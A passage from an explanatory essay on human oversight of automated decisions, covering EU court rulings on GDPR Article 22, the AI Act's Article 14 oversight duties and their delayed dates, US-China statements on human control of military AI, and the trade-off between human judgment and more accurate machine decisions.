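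The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to turn to, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency denied deciding anything. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a refused phone contract, the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data, and that a complex formula doesn't count as one. That partly answers Rudin's complaint that the regulation left unclear whether an explanation must be accurate or complete.

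Article 22 protects a person's standing to object, regardless of whether humans or machines judge better. A bank that follows an excellent score in nearly every case comes under the article. If its staff often depart from the score, the bank has a good argument that it falls outside the article because it isn't drawing strongly on the score, even if those departures make its lending worse.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies design and use AI systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used for hiring, credit, welfare, courts and medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must confirm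 a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 recognises the danger of automation bias but relies heavily on the overseer to resist it. Experiments have found that warnings and training often don't help, and the article doesn't require evidence that the overseer and the machine together do better than the machine alone. A regulator could ask for that evidence, which would show whether the overseer catches errors or is there mainly to be held responsible for them.

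### Human control of military decisions

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty sets a general rule for them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after talks in Shenzhen between Xi and President Donald Trump, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that AI should stay "always under human control".

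"Involved" and "under control" can mean very different things. The Patriot crew were involved in the decision to fire. A US defence directive from 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might satisfy by choosing an area and a type of target, without approving each shot. Neither side specified in its 2026 statement how much time or independent information the person must have, the two things that separated Petrov's position from the Patriot crew's.

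The argument for human control is stronger for nuclear launches than for medicine, in large part because nobody can test a warning system on real nuclear attacks the way a hospital can check a machine's readings of 3,000 scans. An error might also provoke a response from the other side's machines before anyone could correct it. Both practical tests would therefore leave the launch decision to people. A machine would fail Zerilli and colleagues' test because no one can show that it is better than people, and Dhar's because the harm an error could do is practically unlimited.

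### What a worse human decision costs

Keeping a decision with people also wrongs someone when a machine has proved better at making it. If the machine is right in 90% of cases and the person in 75%, leaving 1,000 decisions to the person results in about 150 more errors. A woman whose cancer was missed by a radiologist but would have been found by a program can reasonably ask what she gained from having a human decide, as can a man jailed because a judge overestimated how dangerous he was.

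This reply is very strong when the people affected mainly want a correct answer, as they do from a scan. It is weaker when they are also owed a decision made in a particular way. A prison sentence expresses blame as well as preventing crime, and someone might reasonably think that only a person can blame another person. The reply doesn't refute that view, but anyone who holds it has to say how many more wrong sentences they would accept to have a person decide.

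One compromise is to let the people affected choose. A patient or loan applicant could get the machine's decision first and ask for a human one instead, knowing how often each is wrong. This treats a human decision as a right that people can waive, and roughly matches the safeguards in Article 22. It works best when the person choosing also bears the risk. A defendant who prefers a lenient judge to an accurate score also puts a possible victim at risk, so a legislature has to set the rule for bail.

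Most judges in the bail study had decided before the brief hearing began, so a human decision may also offer defendants much less than the objection implies. A defendant who values being heard by another person has good reason to want a longer hearing, which a court could provide whether or not it also used the score.
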